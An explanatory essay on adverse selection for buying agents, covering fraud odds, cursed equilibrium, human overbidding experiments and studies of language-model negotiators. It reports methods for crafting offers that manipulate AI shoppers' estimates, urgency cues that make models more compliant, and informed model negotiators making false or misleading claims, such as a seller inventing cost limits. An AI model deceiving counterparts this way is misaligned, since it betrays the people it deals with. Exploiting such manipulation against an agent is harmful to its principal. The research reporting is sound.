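The agent needs only a rough estimate of how active the frauds are. The odds of fraud among sellers are 2 to 98. Multiplying them by the number of buyers a fraud contacts for each one an honest seller contacts gives the odds among offers. The agent should accept only if those odds are below 1 to 5, so it should decline if that number is above about ten, and a value of 30 leads to the same decision as 50.

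The agent can also change the odds by approaching a seller itself. If it picks a seller at random from the marketplace's list of members, the chance of fraud is 2 percent again. Picking a random listing doesn't help if each fraudulent seller has posted 50.

Sellers of bad goods also contact more buyers without planning to, because more buyers turn them down. Akkar (2025), in *The (Mis)use of Information in Decentralised Markets*, models a seller who visits buyers one at a time, in random order, until one accepts. No buyer knows how many have already refused. Suppose there are two buyers, the asset is equally likely to be good or bad, and each buyer's private assessment is right 80 percent of the time. If buyers accept only after a favourable assessment, each one refuses a good asset 20 percent of the time and a bad one 80 percent of the time. A buyer is equally likely to be first or second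 in line, and the second gets a visit only if the first refused. So

P(good | visited) = (1 + 0.2) / [(1 + 0.2) + (1 + 0.8)] = 0.4

The visit alone lowers the chance from 0.5 to 0.4. A favourable assessment then raises it to about 0.73, whereas a buyer who ignored the possible earlier refusal would put it at 0.80. With ten buyers, the visit lowers the chance to 0.22 and a favourable assessment raises it only to 0.53.

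### Bargaining and checking

Asking for a lower price is a poor defence against fraud. Suppose the agent in the marketplace asks for 10 dollars off. Honest sellers agree half the time, while frauds always agree because they won't deliver anything anyway. Agreement therefore doubles the odds of fraud, raising its probability from 50.5 to 67 percent. The agent would now gain 30 dollars from an honest seller and lose 90 to a fraud, so it would lose about 50 dollars on average, more than before the discount. It is better to request something that an honest seller can easily grant and a fraud can't, such as payment after delivery.

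The agent could also pay for a check on the seller. Suppose the check gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, whether the seller is honest or not. Of the 198 offers, about 88 honest ones and 10 fraudulent ones pass. The chance of fraud among those that pass is about 10 percent, low enough to accept. The honest deals gain 1,764 and the frauds cost 1,000, leaving 764, or 3.86 per offer checked. Without the check, the agent's best choice would be to decline everything and gain nothing, so the check is worth buying at any price below 3.86. At a price of 2, it is worth buying only if its error rate is below about 13 percent. Above about 16 percent, the check has no value, because accepting the offers that pass would lose money.

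The same check has a different value when the chance of fraud is different.

| Chance of fraud before the check | Best choice without it | Average result without it | Average result with a free check | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | accept | 17.60 | 17.60 | 0 |
| 10% | accept | 8.00 | 15.20 | 7.20 |
| 1 in 6 | either | 0 | 13.33 | 13.33 |
| 50.5% | decline | 0 | 3.86 | 3.86 |
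| 80% | decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. When 2 percent of offers are fraudulent, an offer that fails the check has only a 15.5 percent chance of being fraudulent, so the agent should accept it. When 80 percent are fraudulent, even an offer that passes is too risky. The check is most useful when the agent would otherwise be indifferent between accepting and rejecting.

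Accepting a fraud loses 100, while rejecting an honest seller forgoes a gain of only 20. At the original odds, a check that misses 5 percent of frauds and rejects 20 percent of honest sellers is worth 5.39 per offer, more than the check that misjudges 10 percent of each group.

These values assume that the mix of offers stays the same, but it may change if sellers refused by one buyer go on to the next. *The Surprising Persistence of Bad Signals* gives an example with coin machines. One machine is the first to receive 20 of every 100 counterfeit coins. Like its competitors, it tests only for size, so it accepts 10 of the 20. Its owner then installs a better test that catches 80 percent of counterfeits, and the machine accepts only 4 of its original 20. But people also bring it the coins that failed the size test elsewhere, and it accepts 8 of those, for a total of 12, two more than before.

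Akkar proves that if every buyer in a market gets extra information about offers they would otherwise accept, the total gains from trade rise, because the information can only screen out bad deals. If buyers instead use extra information to accept some offers they would otherwise refuse, the total falls, because a bad seller gets more chances to find a buyer who accepts by mistake. The exception is when those offers would be worth accepting even if every other buyer had refused. Akkar notes that European Central Bank guidelines already call for lenders to be stricter about overruling a bad credit score than a good one. A single agent can still profit from using extra information to accept offers it would otherwise refuse, as in the marketplace example, but it should expect to profit less if many other agents do the same.

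### Evidence that should change the estimate

A fact about an offer changes the odds of fraud according to how much more common it is in fraudulent offers than in honest ones. The next table uses invented percentages to show the calculation, starting from a 50.5 percent chance of fraud.

| What the agent learns | Honest sellers | Frauds | Chance of fraud afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The seller has a reason to sell that the agent can confirm | 60% | 5% | 8% |
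| The seller gives a reason that nobody can confirm | 80% | 80% | 50.5% |
| The seller wants an answer today | 20% | 60% | 75% |
| The seller agrees to an inspection | 80% | 5% | 6% |
| The seller refuses an inspection | 20% | 95% | 83% |

It helps to identify what the counterpart gains from the trade. Ricki Heicklen, a former Jane Street trader who now teaches trading, gave Patrick McKenzie an example in *Think like a trader, with Ricki Heicklen*. An empty parking space in her part of New York is often empty because parking there is about to become illegal. If she sees someone pulling out, she can ask why. If the driver has an appointment across town, that reason for leaving doesn't make the space any worse. Heicklen adds that a trade can be a good sign when the two sides want opposite things. For example, a student who mainly wants the instructor's attention should be glad to get the class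 that nobody else chose.

The agent should also ask why the seller chose it as a buyer. Anyone who has the item could answer the agent's own detailed request, but a message that would suit any buyer is easy to send to thousands. If the seller approached others first, refusals from specialists in this kind of item are worse news than refusals from people who couldn't have judged it.

Time pressure is weaker evidence, because honest sellers have deadlines too and some deadlines are bluffs. Moontower's *Carvana Sandbags* describes selling a 17-year-old car to Carvana, an online dealer whose bid had an expiry date. When the bid expired, Carvana raised it. A deadline can do more harm by leaving no time for a check. In the marketplace example, this removes an option worth 3.86, so declining becomes the best choice.

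An urgent message might also affect a language model for reasons unrelated to probabilities. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) cites a study of safety rules in which appeals to scarcity, authority and what other people do each made models more compliant. It proposes measuring the effect of such cues on shopping agents by the price difference that would cancel it. For example, if an agent would pay 8 dollars more for an item marked "only two left", the label is worth 8 dollars to that agent, whether or not it is true.

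A seller's answer to an inspection request can be informative even before any inspection. In the table, agreement alone lowers the chance of fraud enough to make accepting worthwhile. But fraudulent sellers would soon start agreeing if they learned that the agent never followed up, so the agent has to carry out some of the inspections it asks for.

The agent can multiply the effects of several facts only if each adds something new. If a seller refuses an inspection because the deal must close today, the refusal and the deadline are one piece of evidence, and counting them separately would exaggerate the danger.

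### How far to take the suspicion

In March 2024, Heicklen argued in a widely read post on LessWrong, an online forum, that adverse selection extends far beyond financial markets. She wrote that people offered a deal should ask what others know that they don't, because others have either passed it up or chosen to take the other side. Her examples include a restaurant with free tables next to a full one, an empty subway car on a crowded train, and the food left over several days after Thanksgiving. Another is MoviePass, which sold unlimited movie tickets for about 10 dollars a month and attracted people who went to the cinema far more often than average.

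Some readers objected that several of these examples involve no private information. Nobody hides anything about the leftovers, and a dirty subway car is just bad service. Others added that economists normally use "adverse selection" for cases where worthwhile sales fail because buyers can't tell good from bad, whereas a diner who sees the empty tables can simply expect a worse meal. Another reader replied that the passengers crowding into the other cars probably know something about the empty one, so a newcomer can learn from their behaviour even if none of them is trying to sell anything.

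To a decision-maker, the definition matters less than whether they can see the quality for themselves. A passenger on the platform can't tell that the air conditioning has failed, so the other passengers' choices are useful evidence. Someone who can see that a fruit salad is soggy learns little more from everyone else leaving it.

Another objection was that most everyday trades are good. One reader observed that people don't regret buying milk. Heicklen replied that she had never claimed all available trades are bad, only that they are worse than they seem before one considers why they are available. She also changed the post's title, which had led some readers to think she believed trade couldn't benefit both sides.

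The procedure easily handles buying milk. The shop sells the same cartons to everyone at the same price, so the buyer learns almost nothing about a carton from the offer. The shop earns its ordinary profit margin, and the buyer usually values the milk at well above its price, so the purchase is worthwhile even if the next carton is slightly worse than average. Readers suggested a narrower warning that fits such cases better, which is to be suspicious when the other side doesn't seem to gain anything from the deal.

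The hardest objection is that some people really do know more than their counterparts. A reader quoted the example of the investor Michael Burry from Michael Lewis's *The Big Short*. In 2001, Burry began buying shares in Avant!, a software company accused of stealing a competitor's code. The company had 100 million dollars in cash and was generating 100 million a year, yet the market valued it at only 250 million. He first paid 12 dollars a share and kept buying as the price fell to 2. A few months later, another company bought Avant! for 22 dollars a share. If Burry had assumed that every seller was better informed than he was, he would have missed the profit.

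Other readers replied that he should still have asked what the sellers knew, and would have correctly concluded that he knew more. He had studied the company closely and could explain that others were selling because its managers were going to prison and the publicity was terrible. Both facts were specific and checkable. But the story is a selected example. It comes from a book about investors who turned out to be right, which doesn't show how many others bought falling shares with equal conviction and lost their money.

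Heicklen later described the opposite mistake to McKenzie. In her classes, about a dozen people trade a contract whose payout depends on the total number of siblings that everyone in the room has. Some students never revise their first estimate, no matter how the others trade. Other students assume that the market price is already right, so they never use what they know about their own families. An agent with good information of its own can lose by deferring too much as well as too little.

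### Offers designed to pass the agent's test

The calculations so far treat an offer as a draw from a population. The frauds in the marketplace send everyone the same message, and the number of frauds doesn't depend on how any one agent decides. The problem is different when a counterpart knows what the agent will accept and designs an offer to match.

Suppose an agent buys any second-hand phone priced at least 20 dollars below its own estimate of the phone's value. A seller who knows this rule has a phone worth 50 dollars and finds photographs and wording that lead the agent to estimate 150. The seller asks for 130, the agent accepts, and its principal loses 80. If the principal raises the required discount to 40 dollars, the seller asks for 110 and the principal still loses 60. This seller could profit until the required discount reached 100 dollars, and at that level the agent would reject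 nearly every honest offer.

A limit on the estimated chance of fraud fails in the same way. If the agent accepts every offer it rates below one in six, a skilled fraud will revise the offer until the agent's estimate is 16 percent. That estimate may be accurate for ordinary sellers, but it is little help in judging someone who wrote the offer to get that result.

Fraudsters can defeat a check by trying repeatedly, even without a cleverly designed offer. In the marketplace, the check that is wrong 10 percent of the time lets through 10 of 100 fraudulent offers. If fraudsters resubmit the other 90 once under new names and the check's errors are independent, 9 more get through. The 19 frauds cost the agent 1,900, more than the 1,764 it gains from honest sellers.

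A seller can often discover an agent's rule by watching the agent or testing it. Seven yes-or-no answers are enough to locate a price limit between 0 and 128 dollars to within a dollar. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a more elaborate method, in which a second model acting for one of the sellers receives a record of which of eight products an AI shopper buys over 200 trials. The second model then rewrites the description of that seller's product to appeal to the shopper, without inventing features. A dishonest seller could use the same method and allow invented features. Many agents may also run on the same model, so a description that works on one could work on all of them.

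A fixed limit is still much better than none. Heicklen warns against telling a seller that one will pay whatever the item costs, since this lets the seller choose the price. Some readers answered that a limit makes no practical difference for heavily traded shares, but she pointed out that setting one at, say, ten times the expected price takes almost no effort. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI negotiators, tells its buyer never to accept a price above its reservation price and never to reveal that price. These rules protect a buyer who knows what the good is worth to it, but they give much less protection if the seller can influence the buyer's estimate.

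Learning from experience doesn't solve the problem if the agent learns in a predictable way. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a buyer who uses a standard learning program that favours whichever bid has produced the best average result so far. It proves that a seller who knows this can take almost the full value of everything the buyer gets, by giving items away to high bidders at first and charging them very high prices later.

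In a simple version, each item is worth 10 to the buyer. For the first 100 rounds, the seller gives the item free to anyone who bids 20, and for the next 100 it charges them 20. The buyer has gained 1,000 by the halfway point, so until the last round, bidding 20 has a higher average payoff than staying out. By the end, the buyer has paid 2,000 for 200 items worth 2,000.

*Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to many buyers and showed that the seller needs to know only the general type of learning program. Braverman and colleagues also found a different learning program against which the seller can do no better than charge the best fixed price each time. Language models may make counterparts who adapt in this way more common. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) reports that language models adapt quickly when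 they compete on price with standard learning programs.

One defence is to make the test unpredictable. In *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, Geary and Gouk (2025) studied people who change how they present themselves to pass a known test, such as a bank's rule for granting loans. They proved that choosing at random among several tests, with the best probabilities, is never less accurate than using the best single test. Randomising is more accurate if even the best single test makes errors and two tests tie for best that nobody can game in the same way.

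Suppose a fraud stands to gain 100 dollars, and forging the evidence for each check costs 30. If the agent always uses the same check, the fraud can forge that evidence and make 70. If the agent picks one of four equally good checks at random, each forgery adds only a quarter to the chance of success, so it is worth 25, less than it costs. With only two checks, the fraud could forge the evidence for both for 60 and still make 40.

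The agent has to keep its choice of check secret until the seller can no longer prepare for it. *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification* (2026) distinguishes between settings where people see the randomly chosen test before they respond and settings where they know only the probabilities. In the example with four checks, a fraudulent seller who saw the choice in advance would need only one forgery.

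Keeping the whole rule secret can also backfire. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025) describes a measure called the price of opacity, the difference in errors between a hidden rule and a published one. Geary and Gouk cite earlier work in which hiding the rule made decisions considerably less accurate under certain assumptions. Honest sellers can't supply the right evidence if they don't know what the agent is looking for. An agent could therefore publish the list of documents it may ask for and keep secret only which one it will verify.

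## Why reasoners neglect what acceptance reveals

Finding the right bid in the takeover game takes three lines of calculation, but most people bid between 50 and 75 and lose money. Economists explain this mistake in several ways, and each explanation suggests a different remedy.

### Cursed equilibrium

*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) models a person who correctly predicts how often others will accept but underestimates how much others' decisions depend on what those others know. The person's cursedness, c, is the probability with which they treat the counterpart's action as unrelated to the counterpart's information. At 0 the person is fully rational, and at 1 they ignore the link completely.

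One of their examples is a car at a fixed price of 1,000 dollars. Half of all cars are worthless. The rest are worth 3,000 to a buyer and 2,000 to their owners, who therefore won't sell. A fully cursed buyer knows that half the owners will sell but thinks they are a random half, and so expects a car worth 1,500. A buyer with cursedness c expects a car worth 1,500c, so buys if c is above 2/3 and always gets a worthless car.

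In the takeover game, the owner accepts a bid of b with probability b/100, and the firm is then worth 0.75b on average to the buyer. A fully cursed buyer expects it to be worth 75 whatever the bid. A buyer with cursedness c mixes the two figures and expects a profit of

(b/100) × [(1 − c) × 0.75b + c × 75 − b]

which is largest when

b = 37.5c / (0.25 + 0.75c)

The table shows the results, averaged over all bids, including those the owner refuses.

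| Cursedness | Bid | Profit the buyer expects | Actual average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 11.5 | 0.4 | loses 0.3 |
| 0.25 | 21.4 | 2.0 | loses 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 5.6 | loses 2.3 |
| 1 | 37.5 | 14.1 | loses 3.5 |

Cursed buyers can also bid too little, because they don't see that a higher bid attracts better firms. If the firm is worth three times as much to the buyer as to its owner, the best bid is 100, which earns 50 on average. A fully cursed buyer bids 75 and earns about 28.

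Holt and Sherman (1994) tested both mistakes by varying the range of possible firm values while keeping the firm worth 50 percent more to the buyer than to the seller. Eyster and Rabin compare the average bids in that experiment with their own model's predictions.

| Firm's value to its owner | Best bid | Fully cursed bid | Average bid in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 2 | 2 | 2.03 |
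| 1.5 to 6 | 3 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.74 |

Eagerness to win would push bids up, so it doesn't easily explain the last row. But in both rows where cursedness matters, people erred by more than even a fully cursed buyer would. The same is true of the usual bids of 50 to 75 in the original game, so something besides cursedness must contribute to them.

Cursedness can also lead to bets that the no-trade theorem rules out. In the five-state bet, the chain of refusals still holds as long as both sides' cursedness is below 2/3. Just above that, B starts to accept when the state is 4 or 5, and the bet goes ahead in state 5. Above 8/9, it goes ahead in every state except the first.

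Eyster and Rabin assume that each player settles on a complete plan in advance. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends their model to games that unfold in stages, such as negotiations.

### Rival explanations

Crawford and Iriberri (2007) attribute this neglect to shallow reasoning about other people. In their *level-k* model, a level-0 player doesn't think strategically. A level-1 player best-responds to level-0 players, a level-2 player best-responds to level-1 players, and so on. In an auction, a level-1 bidder who thinks rivals bid at random has no reason to infer anything from beating them, and so overbids.

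The level-k model explains bids less well in the takeover game. If a level-1 buyer thinks the owner accepts or refuses at random, a high bid is no more likely to succeed than a low one, so the buyer should bid zero. If the buyer instead believes, correctly, that the owner accepts any bid that covers the firm's value, the best bid is again zero. Charness and Levin conclude that level-k reasoning can't explain the usual bids in this game, though a different assumption about level-0 players might.

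The remaining explanations don't depend on beliefs about other people. One is that people fail at *contingent reasoning*, which means working out what would follow from an event that hasn't happened yet. A buyer might easily see, after a bid of 60 is accepted, that the firm is worth at most 60 to its owner, but not think of this before bidding. The other is that people find probability difficult, so a buyer might consider what acceptance would imply and still get it wrong.

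### Replacing the seller with a deck of cards

To test whether people make this mistake because of their beliefs about the seller, Charness and Levin removed the seller in an experiment with students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Each participant saw 100 cards on a screen, worth 0 to 99, which the computer then shuffled and turned face down. The participant named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least the card's value, the participant paid the bid and received one and a half times the value.

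Participants kept overbidding. Average bids ranged from 29 to 39, depending on the instructions and the order of the tasks, and only 8 to 40 percent of bids were zero. Reluctance to bid zero can't be the whole reason, because participants also overbid when the best bid was above zero. With cards worth 20 to 119, the best bid is 40, and 83 to 88 percent of bids were higher.

Mistaken beliefs about a seller can't have caused these errors. Charness and Levin accept that a looser version of cursedness might still apply, in which people know that higher bids succeed more often but don't think through why. To test that, they used cards worth either 0 or 99. The sensible bids are then zero and 99, and bidding 99 gives an even chance of gaining 49.50 or losing 99. A fully cursed player would bid zero, because they expect any card to bring 74.25, which is less than 99. Yet only 30 to 59 percent of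 bids were zero, and most of the others were close to 99.

Some participants might have bid because they liked the gamble. To test this, Charness and Levin gave 86 other people a single choice among four lotteries with the same payoffs as bids of 0, 33, 66 and 99, or the equivalent bids when the cards were worth 20 or 119. About 80 percent chose the lottery that matched the best bid. Most people evidently reject the gamble when they are shown what each bid leads to. This is good evidence for a failure of contingent reasoning, although people may behave differently when they choose once than when they bid 30 times in a row.

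### Why feedback teaches so little

People seem to learn little from repeated losses. Ball, Bazerman and Carroll (1991) had people play the takeover game 20 times and told them their result after each round. According to Eyster and Rabin, the average bid fell only from 57 to 55.

The feedback is hard to learn from. A buyer who bids 60 gets no deal 40 percent of the time, loses money 40 percent of the time and makes a profit 20 percent of the time, so only the long-run average shows that the bid is bad. Charness and Levin's card players lowered their next bid 55 percent of the time after a loss, but after buying nothing they were about twice as likely to raise it as to lower it. These reactions cancelled out, and over the whole experiment with values from 0 to 99, the players raised their bids about as often as they lowered them.

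### Making the event visible

Another way to test contingent reasoning is to let the event happen before people decide. *Separating Bayesian Updating from Non-Probabilistic Reasoning* (Levin, Peck and Ivanov, 2015) describes a voting experiment in which Esponda and Vespa (2014) did this. A computer draws a red or blue ball. The participant votes on its colour along with two computer voters that have seen it, and wins money if the majority is right. If the ball is red, both computers vote red. If it is blue, each votes red or blue with fixed probabilities.

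The participant's vote matters only when the computers disagree, and they disagree only when the ball is blue, so the participant should vote blue. In one version everyone votes at once, and the participant has to imagine the disagreement. In the other, the participant votes knowing that the computers have disagreed. Someone who does well only in the second version can draw the inference from the disagreement but doesn't think of the disagreement unprompted. Ngangoué and Schotter (2022), in *The Common-Probability Auction Puzzle*, list the experiment among those in which people had trouble with contingent reasoning.

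They also cite evidence that uncertainty itself makes such reasoning harder, from a version of the takeover game without a seller (Martinez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa, 2019). The two-value card game can be changed to remove the uncertainty. Suppose a participant faces both cards at once, one worth 0 and the other 99, and a single bid applies to both. A bid of 99 buys both cards for 198 and brings in 148.50. The loss is certain, and the participant can see it without imagining alternative outcomes. If people avoid the bid in this form but make it when they face one card at random, uncertainty is part of the reason for their mistake.

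Levin and colleagues made the event visible in an auction. Six bidders competed for a prize with a common value, and each had an estimate within 24 of it (within 12 in one session of each clock format). In a Dutch auction, the price falls on a clock until someone stops it and pays that price. A bidder about to stop the clock can see that nobody else has, which suggests that the others have lower estimates. In a "silent" version, the clock keeps running until every bidder has chosen to stop, and nobody learns who was first until the end. A third group submitted sealed bids. Cursed equilibrium and level-k reasoning each predict that bids will be the same in all three formats.

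| Format | Winner's discount, as a share of the largest possible error | Winner's average result | Bidders who went bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock that stops at the first bid | 49% | loses 2.38 | 26% |
| Silent clock | 33% | loses 7.04 | 40% |
| Sealed bids | 36% | loses 5.74 | 38% |

The hint more than halved the losses but didn't eliminate them, because a bidder with the highest of six estimates needs a 71 percent discount to break even. When Levin and colleagues repeated the auctions with private values, where winning reveals nothing about the prize, the format made no difference. The clock therefore seems to have helped by drawing attention to what winning implies rather than by making people more patient.

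Before the auctions, participants also answered questions about cards. One deck had two cards, one black on both sides and the other black on one side and white on the other. If a random card shows black, the chance that its other side is also black is 2/3, but about 60 percent of participants said one half. Participants also estimated how much an expert would pay to see the visible side of a card from this deck before guessing the hidden side, with 60 euros for a correct guess. The answer is nothing, since black is the best guess whichever color is showing, but 56 percent said 30 euros or more.

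People who did better on either kind of question made larger discounts in the common-value auctions, even after Levin and colleagues controlled for their college entrance test scores. Difficulty with probability therefore seems to matter too. The evidence is weaker than for the effect of the clock, because fewer than one in ten participants passed the probability questions and the larger discounts did not clearly lead to higher profits. Koch and Penczynski's auction experiments similarly suggest that a realistic model must allow for both mistaken beliefs about others and failures of conditioning.

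### A puzzle about probabilities

None of these explanations fits what Ngangoué and Schotter found. They auctioned two kinds of lottery ticket to groups of four students. One kind had a known chance of paying an unknown prize, such as a 60 percent chance of between 30 and 90 credits. The other had a known prize but an unknown chance of paying it, such as 60 credits with a chance between 30 and 90 percent. UCLA Anderson Review's *What Causes Overbidding in Auctions?* compares the second kind to a junk bond, whose payout is known but whose issuer may default. Each bidder received a private estimate of the unknown number. A bidder with an estimate of 71 should value either ticket at 42.60 credits, and the two auctions are strategically identical.

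When the prize was uncertain, people typically bid about 14 credits more than the ticket's expected payoff. When the chance was uncertain, they bid about 4 credits less than the expected payoff, slightly below the equilibrium bid. Winners still lost money in both auctions, an average of 24 credits in the first and 10 in the second.

The lower bids don't show that people better understood what winning revealed when the chance was uncertain. Bids in that auction depended less on the estimates, so bidders could learn less from winning. Winning raised the probability that a bidder had the highest estimate only from 24 to 28 percent, compared with 19 to 36 percent in the other auction.

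Bidders' failure to consider what winning implies also does not explain the high bids for uncertain prizes. In these auctions, the correct adjustment for having the highest estimate is less than 3 credits and is the same for both kinds of ticket. A bidder who ignored it completely would still bid no more than the expected payoff.

In further experiments, Ngangoué and Schotter traced most of the difference to how people valued the tickets. People who priced tickets outside an auction came within about 2.5 credits of the expected payoff for both kinds. But after 40 auctions, bidders overestimated the value of tickets with uncertain prizes. They didn't lower their valuations when asked to suppose that they had the highest of the four estimates. People who answered the same question before any auction lowered theirs by about 1 credit, less than the correct 1.7. In a final experiment, the researchers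 told bidders that they had the highest estimate and gave them the correct expected payoff. Bids for uncertain prizes fell, but many were still too high.

Ngangoué and Schotter suggest that bidders may focus on the high prize they hope to win, whereas turning a percentage into a price forces them to calculate, but they leave the question open. Their results suggest that bidders can overpay in an auction for reasons other than neglecting what winning reveals.

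Breig and Rosato (2024), in *Pre-Analysis Plan for Overbidding and Beliefs in Common-Value Auctions*, designed a test that should separate such neglect from a general tendency to bid high. Five people each see a number between 0 and 5, and a prize is worth the sum of all five. One auction has a single prize, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. The other has four prizes, and the winners pay the lowest bid. Someone who sees 2.50 and ignores what winning implies should bid 12.50 in both. The equilibrium bid is about 8.75 for the single prize, because a bidder who only just wins has a higher number than everyone else. It is about 16.25 with four prizes, because a bidder who only just wins one has a lower number than three of the others. Neglect would therefore cause overbidding in the first auction and underbidding in the second, while eagerness to win would raise bids in both. The plan's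 only results come from a pilot with ten people, too few to settle anything.

### Predictions for language models

These experiments tested people, and a language model may fail for other reasons or not at all. The following are predictions, not findings.

| If a model overbids because of | It should do better when |
|---|---|
| mistaken beliefs about the counterpart | a deck of cards replaces the seller |
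| a failure to consider acceptance in advance | the question begins with an offer that the seller has already accepted |
| difficulty with probability | a program does the calculation, or the question lists every case |
| a focus on the highest possible payoff | the unknown number is a chance instead of a prize |

The findings reported so far don't distinguish between these causes. GPT-4o's losses in common-value auctions came mostly from a larger error that would hide the effect of any of them. The models' failure on the hardest prediction-market puzzle fits the level-k explanation, but a long chain of inferences is also hard for other reasons. The models that Optiver examined seem to have known the inference but sometimes failed to apply it.

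The original takeover game would be a poor test because many textbooks give its answer. A model that bids zero may be repeating that answer, or it may be treating the owner's acceptance as random, which also leads to a bid of zero. Holt and Sherman's ranges are more informative. When the firm is worth between 1.5 and 6 to its owner, a correct reasoner bids 3, a fully cursed one bids 3.56, and one that treats acceptance as random makes the lowest bid allowed. If a model bids 3, the range from 0.5 to 1 would then show whether it reasons correctly or has only learned to bid low, because the correct bid there is 1, the top of the range.

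The experiments with people give mixed support for fixing the problem by instructing an agent, before it names a price, to assume that its offer has been accepted. Seeing that nobody else had stopped the clock helped bidders in the Dutch auction, but being asked to imagine having the highest estimate did not help Ngangoué and Schotter's experienced bidders. If models behave similarly, the agent would also need to calculate the value given acceptance for each price it is considering and compare the results before choosing.

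## Language models bargaining with a better-informed party

In several recent experiments, language models bargain with a party that knows more than they do. In some, the extra knowledge is only about how much the other side would pay or what it wants. In others, as with the stranger's car, it is about the quality of what the buyer gets.

### Knowing the other side's limit

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, two copies of the same model haggle over groceries such as rice, soap and tinned tuna. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's reservation price is between $1.20 and $2.10, and the buyer's is between $2.10 and $3.00. In each of up to six rounds, both sides send a message and name a price at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's asking price, they trade at the midpoint. If they don't reach a deal, both get nothing.

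The experiment has four versions: both sides know both limits, only the seller does, only the buyer does, or neither does. A side that doesn't know the other's limit knows only the range it falls in. Each of the five models played 80 trials of each version, or 320 in total.

With every model, the uninformed side took the larger share of the gains from trade. In theory, the better-informed side should do well, because a seller who knows that the buyer would pay up to $2.50 can hold out for a price just below that.

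| Model | Buyer's share when only the seller knows both limits | Seller's share when only the buyer knows both limits | Buyer's share when both know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 68% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% | 64% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 66% | 62% | 53% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 67% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58% | 64% | 56% |

If the seller would take $1.50 and the buyer would pay $2.50, the Claude Sonnet figures correspond to a price of about $1.79 when only the seller knows both limits and $2.18 when only the buyer does. (One sentence in the paper has the uninformed side giving ground, but its tables consistently show the opposite.)

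The informed side tried to mislead. GPT-5.2 read the conversations, with access to both limits, and scored the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true claims, 2 meant keeping quiet without misleading, and 4 meant being helpful against its own interest. The averages ranged from 1.01 to 1.26. On a similar scale for credulity, where 2 meant weighing claims critically, the uninformed side averaged between 2.25 and 2.69, which is mildly trusting.

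A false claim could get an agent a better price in a single trial. In one trial where neither side knew the other's limit, a Claude Opus seller would have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread. It told the buyer that $1.50 barely covered the flour and its time, and later that it couldn't go below $2.30. The buyer, whose limit was $2.64, paid $2.30, which gave the seller about three quarters of the gains from trade.

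On average, though, misleading claims did not get the informed side a good price. The paper's explanation is *anchoring*, the tendency to settle near the first number mentioned. A side that has to guess the other's limit opens with an ambitious offer, and the informed side moves toward it. The informed side's claims about its costs aren't credible enough to pull the price back, while a low bid makes no claim that could be doubted. This explanation fits the results, including the fairly even split when neither side knew the other's limit. But the experiment did not vary the opening offers, so it can't show that they caused the outcome.

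The uninformed side also risked little. Each side knew what the goods were worth to itself, and the two ranges never overlapped, so a mutually beneficial price always existed. At $2.10, for example, no possible buyer or seller of rice could lose. A buyer who believed a false claim about the seller's costs might overpay by 50 cents but would still get bread worth more to it than the price. The experiment therefore tests credulity about price, but not whether a buyer suspects a hidden defect when a seller agrees too readily, because nothing the seller knew affected the bread's value to the buyer.

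### Knowing what the other side wants

The informed models may have done badly because they didn't take in what they had been told. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce checked this in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) by reading the models' written reasoning. They had two agents negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery date, color and warranty, and gave each agent randomly drawn priorities. In some versions, one or both agents also received a ranked list of the other's priorities, with advice on how to exploit it.

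The main experiment used the model Qwen3-235B, with 100 negotiations per version. Each side's result was scored from 0 (equally happy to walk away) to 1 (its ideal deal). When only the seller had the list, the buyer's average result rose by 0.069 and the seller's fell by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three times its margin of error. The seller's loss is small enough to be chance, but the seller did not profit from its information. A buyer with the list gained only 0.016. With another model, DeepSeek-R1, giving the seller the list again helped the buyer, by 0.070, and did nothing for the seller.

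The informed buyers had understood the list. By halfway through the negotiation, more than 70 percent of what they had written about the seller's priorities was correct. Before any offers, one buyer wrote that the seller wanted a high price, preferred to sell a sedan and cared little about the trade-in value or down payment, so the buyer could push for better terms on those two.

The language models failed to trade one concession for another. A seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a luxury interior should agree to it only in return for a higher price. But when informed sellers moved toward what the buyer wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own priorities or even did worse on them. When the two sides wanted different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, the buyer got its choice in 63 to 91 percent of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior got a price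 that differed by less than $1,000 from what other sellers got.

The final price correlated much more strongly with the first price proposed than with how much either side cared about price. This correlation is better evidence for anchoring than the grocery experiment provides, but it doesn't establish causation. The instructions may also have encouraged concessions, since they told both sides that reaching a deal was important and that any acceptable deal was better than none.

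Cosentino and colleagues then tried to correct the problem by making both agents write a plan before each offer, naming something to give and something to ask for. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent, and the deals were no more efficient. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15 percent down payment if the seller would take its old car at $7,000. The seller then offered free accessories if the price of the old car went back down to $5,000. Each offer made sense by itself, but the seller's reversed the increase that the buyer had asked for in exchange for the down payment.

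Information does raise profits under some bargaining rules. Erdogan and colleagues tested ten models, including newer ones such as GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, in a game where one side makes a single offer and the other accepts or refuses. When the seller made the offer, knowing the buyer's exact limit raised its profit with all ten models, compared with a version where both sides knew only whether a profitable deal existed. When the buyer made the offer, the same knowledge left the seller no better off with nine of the ten. This makes sense because a seller who can only accept or refuse needs to know only its own cost.

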